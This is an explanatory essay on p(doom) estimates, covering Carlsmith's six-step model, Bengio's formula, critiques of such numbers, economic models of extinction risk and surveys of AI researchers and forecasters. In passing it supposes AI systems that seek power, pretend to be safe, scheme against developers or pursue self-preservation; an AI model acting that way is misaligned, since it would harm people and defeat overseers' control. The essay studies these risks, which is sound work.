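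Even *In partial defence of p(doom)* makes only modest claims for the term. Its writer thinks that the number isn't very useful in a conversation between two people who already know the basics, that people may mean different things by it, and that it isn't particularly worth spreading.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Many people choose a p(doom) by intuition, but a few have calculated one from the probabilities of separate steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which he later condensed in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, hacking or political strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that understand how power over people would help those plans. He divided the question of whether such systems would cause an existential catastrophe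 by 2070 into steps, and estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability given the earlier steps | Probability of all steps so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build such systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
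| Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith explained each number. He gave only 40% to the claim about difficulty because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and he thought an AI successfully pretending to be safe was a fairly specific kind of failure. He gave 40% to disempowerment because $1 trillion of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from a loss of all human control. He also thought the world might act after seeing damage on that scale.

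He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit the steps, and he was not confident in the result. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He was also generally suspicious of such detailed stories about the future, and he noted that he mostly discussed the subject with friends and colleagues who already worried about it.

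In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, at least double what it had been. This didn't require a large change of mind. If each of the first five probabilities rises by about 15% of its value, so that 65% becomes 75% and 40% becomes 46%, the result is 10.4%.

Such a calculation is useful mainly because other people can substitute their own numbers. Rohin Shah did so in the *Alignment Newsletter* before looking at Carlsmith's figures. He got 3%, decided that he had set one step too low, and ended at about 4%. He could then explain that he was slightly less worried than Carlsmith because he expected more from people's efforts to fix the problem. He added that the difference was tiny compared with their uncertainty.

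### How Bengio reached 20%

Bengio's calculation has fewer parts. According to ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), he gave a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade. He thought it more than 50% likely that AI, or people using it, would then turn against humanity on a large scale, and he put the chance of holding off such attacks at "maybe 50 per cent". Multiplied together, these figures give 12.5% to 25%, depending on how much more than 50% he meant, and they give 20% if he meant 80%.

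In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio set out a similar method more exactly and invited readers to supply their own numbers. It uses four statements:

- **A.** Within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a medium-sized company can afford.
- **B.** If so, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- **C.** If A is true, someone will instruct such an AI in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
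- **D.** If A is true and B or C happens, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)).

If B and C are independent, the part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them happens. Bengio's FAQ gives no values for the formula. As an illustration, if B and C are each 55% likely, the bracket is about 80%. If the other two terms are each 50%, the risk is then about 20%.

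All four statements assume that governments make no important changes to regulation. The result is therefore a warning about what could happen if governments do little. Someone who expects them to act should have a lower overall p(doom).

The formula can also help people compare policies. Bengio wrote that restricting access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. Suppose the 80% in the illustration comes from many users who each add a small, independent risk. With a thousandth as many users, the 80% falls to about 0.16%, and the overall risk falls from 20% to 0.04%. This assumes that the people who keep access are no more dangerous than those who lose it, which may not be true of governments or armies.

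### Whether long calculations give low answers

A calculation like Carlsmith's may give a low answer simply because it has many steps. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose a catastrophe needs six things to happen, and each is 90% likely once the earlier ones have happened. The true risk is 53%. But people are often reluctant to write a number as high as 90%, and if they write 75% each time, they get 18%.

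People also struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true. If AI systems have already done $1 trillion of damage, the world must have failed to control them despite many warnings, which makes a further failure more likely. Someone who doesn't take this into account will set the later probabilities too low. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the steps were false. Carlsmith listed all three problems himself.

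Rob Bensinger of MIRI made the complaint differently in a comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. An estimate of 5% implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which he thought was far too high. To him, the world seemed to be heading for catastrophe unless something surprising happened. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, instead of how it could avoid catastrophe. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, thought it might be more natural to treat the risk as several separate ways things could go wrong.

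Carlsmith replied that a shorter calculation can also mislead, because a person who estimates the conclusion directly may forget how many things it depends on, and some events really do need many things to happen. He also repeated the exercise with only three steps, to which he gave 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this proved much, because he had tried to keep his answers consistent and was used to thinking in six steps.

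His critics are right that the choice of steps can affect the result, but it doesn't always lower the estimated risk. If someone lists five things that must go right for humanity to survive and gives each an 80% chance, survival comes out at 33% and doom at 67%. Here the same reluctance to give high probabilities makes the risk look larger. So a careful forecaster should do the calculation both ways and find out why the answers differ. Bengio's formula avoids part of the problem by allowing for either deliberate misuse or an AI with dangerous goals.

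Carlsmith's steps also cover only AI systems that seek power. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* uses a model meant to include every kind of AI catastrophe. The model puts the probability of an existential catastrophe, if people develop AGI by 2070, at about 6% from loss of control and about 12% from all causes. By that estimate, a figure like Carlsmith's omits about half the risk if it is treated as a complete p(doom).

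### What the number does in a decision

Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) argues that even a small contribution from mathematicians could be worthwhile, because reducing the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save over eight million lives in expectation.

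The calculation multiplies the number of people alive, a little over eight billion, by the reduction in risk. The 0.1% has to mean a tenth of a percentage point, for example a fall from 10% to 9.9%. Cutting a 10% risk by a thousandth of itself would save only about 800,000 expected lives. Gowers also offered the 0.1% only as a supposition, and nobody knows how much mathematicians could reduce the risk.

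The level of p(doom) doesn't appear in this calculation. A fall from 50% to 49.9% saves as many expected lives as a fall from 5% to 4.9%. The level only limits how much risk there is to remove. If LeCun is right that the risk is below 0.01%, removing all of it would save at most about 800,000 expected lives, which is still a lot. This supports Shapira's view that the rough size of the number matters much more than its exact value. Bengio told ABC News that even a 0.1% chance of doom would have worried him enough to devote the rest of his life to preventing it.

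But people can't work out how to respond from a high number alone. Bengio's 20% estimate led him to call for slower AI development. Carlsmith, who puts the risk above 10%, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he was joining Anthropic, a company at the frontier of that development, to help design the character of its AI.

### How much risk faster growth would justify

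The level of p(doom) matters more when people decide whether to build superintelligence at all, because the same technology might make everyone far richer. Economists have studied this choice with models in which a benevolent planner weighs the gains from growth against the chance of extinction. The planner's choice depends heavily on how much people who are already rich benefit from extra wealth.

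A simple example shows why. Suppose being dead counts as 0 and a year of life at today's living standards counts as 5. In one version, each doubling of income adds about 0.7, however rich people already are. In the other, the benefit of extra income levels off and adds at most 1 in total. A small pay rise today is worth the same in both. The highest risk of extinction worth accepting is the gain from extra income divided by that gain plus 5.

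| Increase in income | Highest acceptable risk if benefits never level off | Highest acceptable risk if benefits level off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 32% | 15% |
| 100 times | 48% | 17% |
| 1,000,000 times | 73% | 17% |

Someone who shares Bengio's 20% estimate would accept the gamble if benefits never level off, but refuse it if they do, however large the increase in income. Counting a year of life as 5 is also an assumption. If it counts as 20, the highest acceptable risk when benefits level off never rises above 5%. The example also treats the choice as now or never, when people might be able to wait until the technology is safer.

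In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) used a fuller model to ask how much extinction risk a planner should tolerate for faster growth, and how much to pay to reduce it. They assumed that AI can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions. If the AI's goals match human welfare, the economy grows about as fast as the supply of computing power and robots, or 20–30% a year. At 25% a year, incomes would be a hundred times higher after about 21 years. If the AI's goals don't match human welfare, humanity may die out, at once or later.

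When Growiec and Prettner give the planner a level of risk aversion they consider realistic, the planner pays a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If nobody can reduce the risk to zero, the planner may prefer not to build the AI at all. They found that only letting the benefits of wealth grow without limit could reverse this result. The gains from abundance can then outweigh the expected loss from extinction, a point they credit to a 2024 paper by Jones. Even in that case, the planner pays a lot to make extinction less likely.

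They also assume that shortages of energy and hardware won't hold back growth, which makes AI look more attractive, and they leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, which makes it look safer than it may be. They judge outcomes only by their effect on humans.

Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. Their model gives good reason to think that reducing extinction risk would be worth a lot of money. But the case for spending more also depends on how much risk another billion dollars of research would remove, which the model doesn't show.

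## The view that p(doom) misleads

Many people who object to p(doom) think that AI is very dangerous. Yudkowsky, one of them, has asked people to stop trading the number and explained why in a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He said he had spent two decades telling people to stop swapping made-up dates for AGI at parties, and just as they seemed to be listening, they began swapping p(doom)s instead. He objects partly to the number's use as a badge of identity, but mostly to the number itself.

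### What people do about the danger

Yudkowsky wants estimates of doom to be "action-conditional", which means that they should state what people do about the danger. An overall p(doom) blends several estimates of this kind. If governments either intervene or don't, then

P(doom) = P(intervene) × P(doom | intervene) + P(don't intervene) × P(doom | don't intervene).

Suppose someone is 95% sure that governments will stop dangerous AI development in time. They put the chance of doom at 2% if governments do and 90% if governments don't, so their overall p(doom) is 6.4%. A listener may take such a low figure to mean that governments don't need to act, even though the speaker thinks AI will probably kill everyone unless governments step in. If enough listeners relax and the chance of intervention falls to 50%, the speaker's p(doom) rises to 46%.

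A high figure can discourage people too, because it sounds like a fact of nature that nobody can change. Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. If the head of an AI company says publicly that rival companies almost certainly won't slow down, the rivals have reason to think this company won't either.

The objection has less force for an ordinary person, whose p(doom) would be almost the same whatever they did. Someone who spent their life campaigning for a treaty might change the risk by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and they can include their own plans in the estimate. But this is a poor reply for a president, or for the public as a whole. Voters together decide an election, even though a single vote almost never does. Small reductions in risk can also be worth making. According to Gowers, Tsimerman admits that an international treaty would probably do far more for safety than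 better mathematical theory, but still thinks mathematicians should help.

### Equal numbers and opposite views

Yudkowsky also complains that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models" of the world. In the example below, three people each have a p(doom) of 30% and think governments are 50% likely to intervene.

| What the person believes | Doom if governments intervene | Doom if they don't | Overall |
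| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies will probably build something lethal unless someone stops them | 5% | 55% | 30% |
| Alignment is either easy or hard, and governments can't change that | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Governments would make things worse, for example by starting a military race | 45% | 15% | 30% |

If a survey measured only p(doom), everyone in the table would appear to agree completely, even though the person in the first row should campaign for intervention and the person in the last row against it.

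Any summary leaves things out, and a listener can ask for the reasons. The harder question is whether putting a number on a belief helps the person who holds it. Yudkowsky thinks his intuitions about doom are only rough log-odds, and that forcing a mind to express them as numbers may do "violence" to it. One commenter on the thread replied that numbers are clearer than words and let people check whether their beliefs are consistent. Another compared a probability to the concluding sentence of an essay, which sums up the writer's thinking but shouldn't be used in calculations.

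Yudkowsky may be right about his own mind, but Carlsmith's six steps are a good counterexample to any general rule, because they let Shah pinpoint where he and Carlsmith disagreed.

### No training and no base rate

Yudkowsky adds that most people have never had the basic training in calibration that would make their number meaningful. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that even the best forecasters can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI well enough for governments to rely on their estimates.

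They begin by arguing that a government must justify to its citizens any restriction on what they may do with AI. If the justification is a probability, somebody must be able to explain where it came from, whereas a person who offers odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them.

One way to estimate a probability is from a record of similar events, called a reference class. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether people will build superintelligence and whether they will lose control of it.

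A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger, rarer ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

The remaining option is to judge forecasters by their track records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate how many predictions it would take to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, it takes about a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses the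 squared error, it takes about a trillion. If the cautious forecaster's minimum is ε instead of 1%, these numbers grow roughly as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶.

The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 predictions would be enough under the logarithmic score. About 1,000 would be enough if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Enough predictions can therefore reveal a forecaster who exaggerates small risks. But nobody has 1,000 questions that resemble extinction from AI, so the missing reference class is the more serious problem.

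Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the existing estimates are too high. People who already worry about AI are more likely to join the AI safety and forecasting communities. The logarithmic score also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that estimates could be too low for other reasons but leave those aside, because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. Someone could instead place the burden on companies to show that superintelligence is safe before building it.

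A reader pointed out that uncertainty about the risk is a problem for both sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk), and it's hard to see how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They recommended policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader wanted the same policies to help if the risk is high, which is a fair demand but could be hard to meet.

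Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) dismissed Narayanan and Kapoor's argument as a misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Scott Alexander that probabilities of unique events make sense in principle. They think p(doom) estimates in particular are unreliable.

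The criticism better fits Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, which argues that a p(doom) describes only the speaker's state of mind, because nothing in the world can correct it. In 1662, the London merchant John Graunt used parish death records to show that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six, and anyone could check his figure. But if someone puts the chance of doom at 30%, no outcome would prove them wrong. That is true of any single forecast. The essay also concedes that subjective probabilities are useful where forecasters can check their record, so its real objection is again the lack of comparable cases.

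Hinton agrees with much of this, although reporters quote his 10–20% more than almost any other estimate. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* records an interview in which he gave a 20% chance of catastrophe within 20 years and warned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". He said much the same to CNN in August 2026. The following month he told the BBC that 10% seemed reasonable but that nobody knew how to estimate the risk, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *"AI教父"辛顿* (2026). He also said it would be silly to put the risk at only 1%.

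Those remarks are hard to reconcile, because someone who can't estimate a risk can't easily rule out 1%. Perhaps he meant that a 1% estimate requires 99% confidence that things will go well, and that nobody can justify that much confidence about machines smarter than people. That would be a reason to worry even without a good estimate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who take p(doom) seriously often adjust their own figure towards other people's, as Hinton did when he went from above 50% to 10–20%. The published numbers are therefore not independent, which is a problem for anyone who averages them.

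The average of several guesses can be more accurate than most of the guesses themselves if people's errors are independent, because high and low guesses partly cancel. Suppose one expert's reading of the evidence gives a p(doom) of 10% and another's gives 50%. The average is 30%. But if the second expert hears the first one's figure, moves halfway towards it and announces 30%, the average of the announced figures is 20%. The first expert's evidence then counts three times as much as the second's, although neither knows more. As other experts adjust to those two, the estimates converge, and outsiders may mistake the agreement for stronger evidence.

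Forecasting tournaments can have a similar problem. The organisers of a 2022 tournament on existential risks couldn't wait to see whether forecasts about extinction came true, so they rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the published medians now give later forecasters an obvious number to stay close to.

Giving two figures, as Hinton did, avoids much of the confusion. Another remedy is to report how the evidence changed your odds instead of your final estimate. Suppose a natural pessimist starts at 80%, or odds of 4:1 in favour of doom. They then learn of a promising safety technique, and judge that such a discovery is four times as likely in a world that avoids doom as in one that doesn't. Their odds fall to 1:1, so they now say 50%. A listener who started at 10% and hears only "50%" might become more worried. If the listener knew about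 the discovery and judged it the same way, their odds would fall from 1:9 to 1:36, and their p(doom) would drop to about 3%.

This is a better way to share evidence, but it is difficult. Few people could say what they believed before they saw any evidence, and even fewer keep track of how much each argument changed their minds.

### How the public hears a percentage

Isaac King, who also wants to reduce the risk from AI, argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that the term is bad rhetoric. Explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, and so does the idea that AI might kill everyone. King thinks people who hear the two together will reject both. He notes that campaigners got the world to worry about climate change, nuclear war and asteroids while largely keeping their numerical estimates to academic settings.

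King would rather introduce people to probabilities through harmless subjects, such as a 60% chance of going to a party. To a general audience, he would describe AI by saying something like "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology". A commenter thought this would lead straight to the argument that every technology is risky and people are still alive, which is hard to answer without probabilities. King replied that the other person would then have been the one to bring up probabilities. He called his post "complete speculation", based partly on many arguments on Twitter.

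Some of what happened in September 2026 fits his prediction. After Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, several writers attacked the percentage. Wright (2026), in *'P(doom)' Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, advised readers of the technology site Gizmodo to be skeptical of such warnings. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called the figure "a hunch with a percent sign" and added that averaging baseless numbers produces another baseless number. (Shendruk also misreported Hubinger's estimate as being for 2030, several years earlier than he had said.) The Spectator called the notation "pseudo-scientific". These writers are journalists, though, and other readers may have been alarmed rather than dismissive.

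Other critics worry that the public will trust the number too much. *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (Gold, 2026) argued that people who hear "10%" from a senior safety researcher assume it is an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* (Valentine, 2026) explained that people assume this because the probabilities most of them meet, in rain forecasts, polls and the odds for surgery, come from well-understood procedures. If a financial adviser told you that your savings had a 0.05% chance of being wiped out and later admitted to guessing, you would probably be angry, even if the guess was sincere. Valentine suggests, among other things, making the situation clear, but knows of no great short-term solution.

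Officials can misread the numbers as well. Lina Khan, while chairing the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that 15% was about a thousand times too high for that label. They think experts are expressing vague fears as precise-looking numbers, and that policymakers then take only a vague sense of fear from them.

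Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, complained that Hinton's figure of 10–20% was based on neither science nor research. According to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), Hinton answered that he wasn't making a prediction, only trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said that if someone told you a car had a 10% chance of overturning, you wouldn't get in. The comparison depends on the 10% being roughly right, because people get into cars every day knowing that there is some small chance of a fatal crash.

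### The conversation that numbers can replace

The economist and columnist Tim Harford worries more broadly that people exchange numbers when they should be discussing what to do. In *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), he observed that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation. His example is Louis XI's astrologer, who suspected that the king meant to kill him. When the king asked him to predict his own death, the astrologer said it would come three days before the king's.

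An accurate forecast can still leave out what people need to know to prepare. Harford described a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, measured in millions of instructions per second, but didn't think seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. Even a perfect forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops and games consoles. Similarly, a government that learned that the risk of doom was exactly 10% still wouldn't know whether to prepare for an engineered virus or a gradual loss of control.

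Exchanging p(doom)s can begin a serious conversation, though Harford doubts that this "ritual exchange" is a good way to do so. He thinks such conversations should cover jobs and misinformation as well as extinction. In his BBC interview, Hinton responded to an estimate like Hubinger's and went on to discuss cyberattacks, deadly viruses and the case for global regulation, as 凤凰网 reported. The number was useful there because the interviewer went beyond it.

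### Other questions to ask

Yudkowsky suggests that people ask one another for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction. One commenter who answered thinks nobody can reliably align a superintelligence, even in principle. If AGI requires models several orders of magnitude larger than today's, this person's policy would be a permanent worldwide halt that the United States and China enforce militarily. If someone could build AGI with a training run costing less than $50 million, the commenter thinks perhaps no policy would be enough. A p(doom) alone would not have shown how much this person's view depends on the cost of training.

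Other commenters found the question confusing. They couldn't tell whether the policy would belong to the United Nations, American regulators or the staff of one company, or how small the chance of extinction had to be for a policy to count as preventing it. A defender of the question answered that "replace the broken hinge" is a good reply to someone who asks how to fix a door, and nobody insists on the probability that it will work. But the future is much harder to predict than the result of a door repair. Another commenter imagined asking in 1920 for the minimum policy that would prevent Germany from invading France in the next fifty years, and thought it better to ask which policies would support peace, and how. That version keeps the useful part of Yudkowsky's question without demanding a guarantee.

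Some of the discussion was about how to fix the original wording. One proposal was to ask what policy would make preventing extinction from AI no longer civilization's top priority. Another was to ask what would reduce the risk to roughly that of nuclear war, though anyone who answers that has to estimate two probabilities.

Probability estimates are more useful when they are conditional on a policy. One commenter thinks constantly about the chance of an AI takeover under different conditions, such as whether AI systems are scheming against their developers and whether a leading company is three years ahead of its rivals. Comparing those chances shows where more work would reduce the risk most.

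The conditions can be hard to define, however. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted that scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming nobody deflects them, and the risk from climate change by assuming nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such baseline, the reader said, because companies make their systems easier to control in order to sell them. Christiano had raised the same difficulty. The reader concluded that the probabilistic approach was useless. That seems too strong, because a government can compare a treaty with its present laws without knowing what would happen if nobody tried to reduce the risk.

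More detailed questions take more work to answer. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. It asked separately about harm from too little technical safety research and harm from AI systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. In 2023 he made a much more elaborate chart of people's views. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* says the chart is too complex to be useful except as an occasional survey.

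The same post recommends that most people give a range, which is clearer than "probably" and less precise than an exact figure. But an honest range can be very wide. Commenters on King's post argued about what it would mean for an estimate of 10% to be wrong by a factor of ten. If the factor applies to the odds of 1 to 9, the range runs from 1 to 90 to 10 to 9, or about 1% to 53%. That range excludes both LeCun's view and Yampolskiy's, but a government would probably act very differently at 1% than at 53%. A listener also needs to know what kind of uncertainty the range represents. Aaronson's 5–50% covers different definitions of doom, whereas someone else might give the same range because they are unsure how likely doom is under a single definition.

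Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, declined to give an interviewer a number. He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff figures "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". A commenter on the post that quotes him thought it would be "crazy" never to give an overall estimate when talking about the risk of an AI takeover, and another thought people who work on preventing one should have at least a rough prediction. Refusing also leaves the public unsure how worried an expert is, and it may not keep anyone off the lists of estimates. Yudkowsky avoids thinking in these terms, but Shendruk still lists him at more than 95%.

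Narayanan and Kapoor want forecasters to predict things that can be checked within a few years, such as how AI affects jobs or how much armies spend on it. Even these questions need careful wording. When they wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this as doing well in graduate exams. Cosmos Institute similarly prefers claims that experiments can refute, such as the claim that a certain training method will make an AI deceptive. It notes that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one, and suggests that they fund several approaches and set thresholds for observable harm. But it concedes that findings about deceptive AI aren't enough on their own to decide how much to spend on alignment rather than on pandemics.

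## Whether the estimates carry information

Nobody can check a p(doom) against the outcome, but researchers have collected thousands of them, which allows some indirect tests. If the numbers reflect knowledge, a small change in a question's wording shouldn't change them much, and well-informed people's estimates should move closer together after they hear one another's evidence.

### What AI researchers answer

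The largest collection of estimates comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods describes the 2024 results as "coming soon", and researchers writing in November 2026 still used the figures from October 2023.

In the 2023 round, 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues replied. Each received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Nearly everyone also judged the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

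| What AI Impacts asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The mean answers were much higher than the medians. For the 100-year deadline, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, reports the mean, 14.4%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes headlines that used the median, 5%. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 75%. Their median is 5%, their mean is 14.4%, and four of them give at least 10%, much as in the real survey. Without the person who says 75%, the mean would be 7.7% and the median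 would still be 5%. The median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. The mean makes sense if you think each researcher is equally likely to be right, but a few very worried people largely determine it.

Wording affected the answers in ways that are hard to defend. A loss of control is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so the question about it should have produced lower answers than the general question, but its median was 10% and the general question's was 5%. The medians exaggerate the difference, because people tend to answer in round numbers and a few changed answers can move a median from 5% to 10%. The share giving at least 10% was 47% for the general question and 51% for the one about loss of control, a difference that could be chance.

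The question about "extremely bad" effects is a bigger problem. It assumes the machines exist and covers other disasters besides extinction, so its answers should be higher than those to the other questions. But the mean answer was 9%, against 16.2% for the general question about extinction. One likely reason is that respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, which reminded them of the other possibilities.

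The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 study by the institute that found a far larger effect. When the institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for a "1 in X" chance and gave example odds, such as those of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

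AI Impacts replies that someone who meant one in a million would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%, and that nobody seems to have replicated the result. This is a fair defence of its respondents, many of whom gave 10% or more. But both formats influence the answer. On a percentage scale, 1% feels like the smallest possible answer, while a list of freak accidents makes extinction seem like one of them.

### The researchers who did not reply

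AI Impacts paid many of its respondents $50 and sent several reminders, but 85% of the people it reached didn't take part. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation.

Some evidence suggests that the survey didn't disproportionately attract people worried about AI risk. The invitation gave the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people quit when extinction came up. Respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. However, women responded at about two-thirds of the overall rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates, so their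 underrepresentation made the overall result less alarming.

AI Impacts had 18,459 working addresses, and 58% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about "extremely bad" effects gave them at least a 5% chance. That is nearly 1,600 people, or about one in twelve of everyone contacted. Even if every researcher who didn't answer would have put the risk at zero, the survey disproves the claim that nobody who works on AI takes the danger seriously. But it can't establish the typical estimate as firmly as the headlines implied.

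A self-selected audience can give a very different estimate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people a version of the first AI Impacts question before an event on the subject at Harvard. Their mean answer was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the estimate probably differed mainly because people who go to such events are already worried.

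Another complaint is that asking about extinction suggests the idea to respondents. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that avoided this by asking over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3% put existential risks first. This counters the impression that the field thinks about little else, but it measures researchers' priorities, not the probabilities they assign. Someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which they may regard as certain. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

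### Forecasters who argued for months

AI researchers know the technology but may be poor forecasters, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought specialists together with 88 superforecasters, people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments. The participants spent months making forecasts, explaining their reasoning to one another and trying to change one another's minds. One of the organisers discusses the tournament in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

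Superforecasters and AI experts stayed far apart on the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts, about eight times as high. The median among 15 experts on existential risk in general was 4.75%. Because there were so few AI experts, the 95% confidence interval for their median is wide, from 0.49% to 10%, but even its lower end is above the superforecasters' median.

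The superforecasters' records are a weak reason to prefer their estimates. They earned those records mostly on political and economic questions that were resolved fairly soon, and there is little evidence that the skill carries over to forecasting a new technology over eight decades. The experts' estimates are weakened by the self-selection that Narayanan and Kapoor suspected. The discussions may not have been very good either, as one participant later complained that only about a third of their group had taken part.

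The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Both groups estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, which included a collapse in population or human well-being as well as extinction. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the concerned group's estimate was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The institute chose the participants because they disagreed and held extreme views, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.

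The participants looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds as much as possible. Simple arithmetic limits how much any such question can do. If E is some warning sign, then

P(doom | E) ≤ P(doom) / P(E).

A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% and gives a warning sign a 10% chance of appearing can't rise above 1.2% when it does without contradicting their earlier estimates. To reach 20%, they would have to see something they had given at most a 0.6% chance. The concerned group's estimates can move further. Someone who puts the risk at 20% and gives a sign a 50% chance might rise to 35% if it appears and fall to 5% if it doesn't. So even if both groups agree on what to watch for, they will probably still disagree in 2030, unless something happens that the sceptics considered almost impossible.

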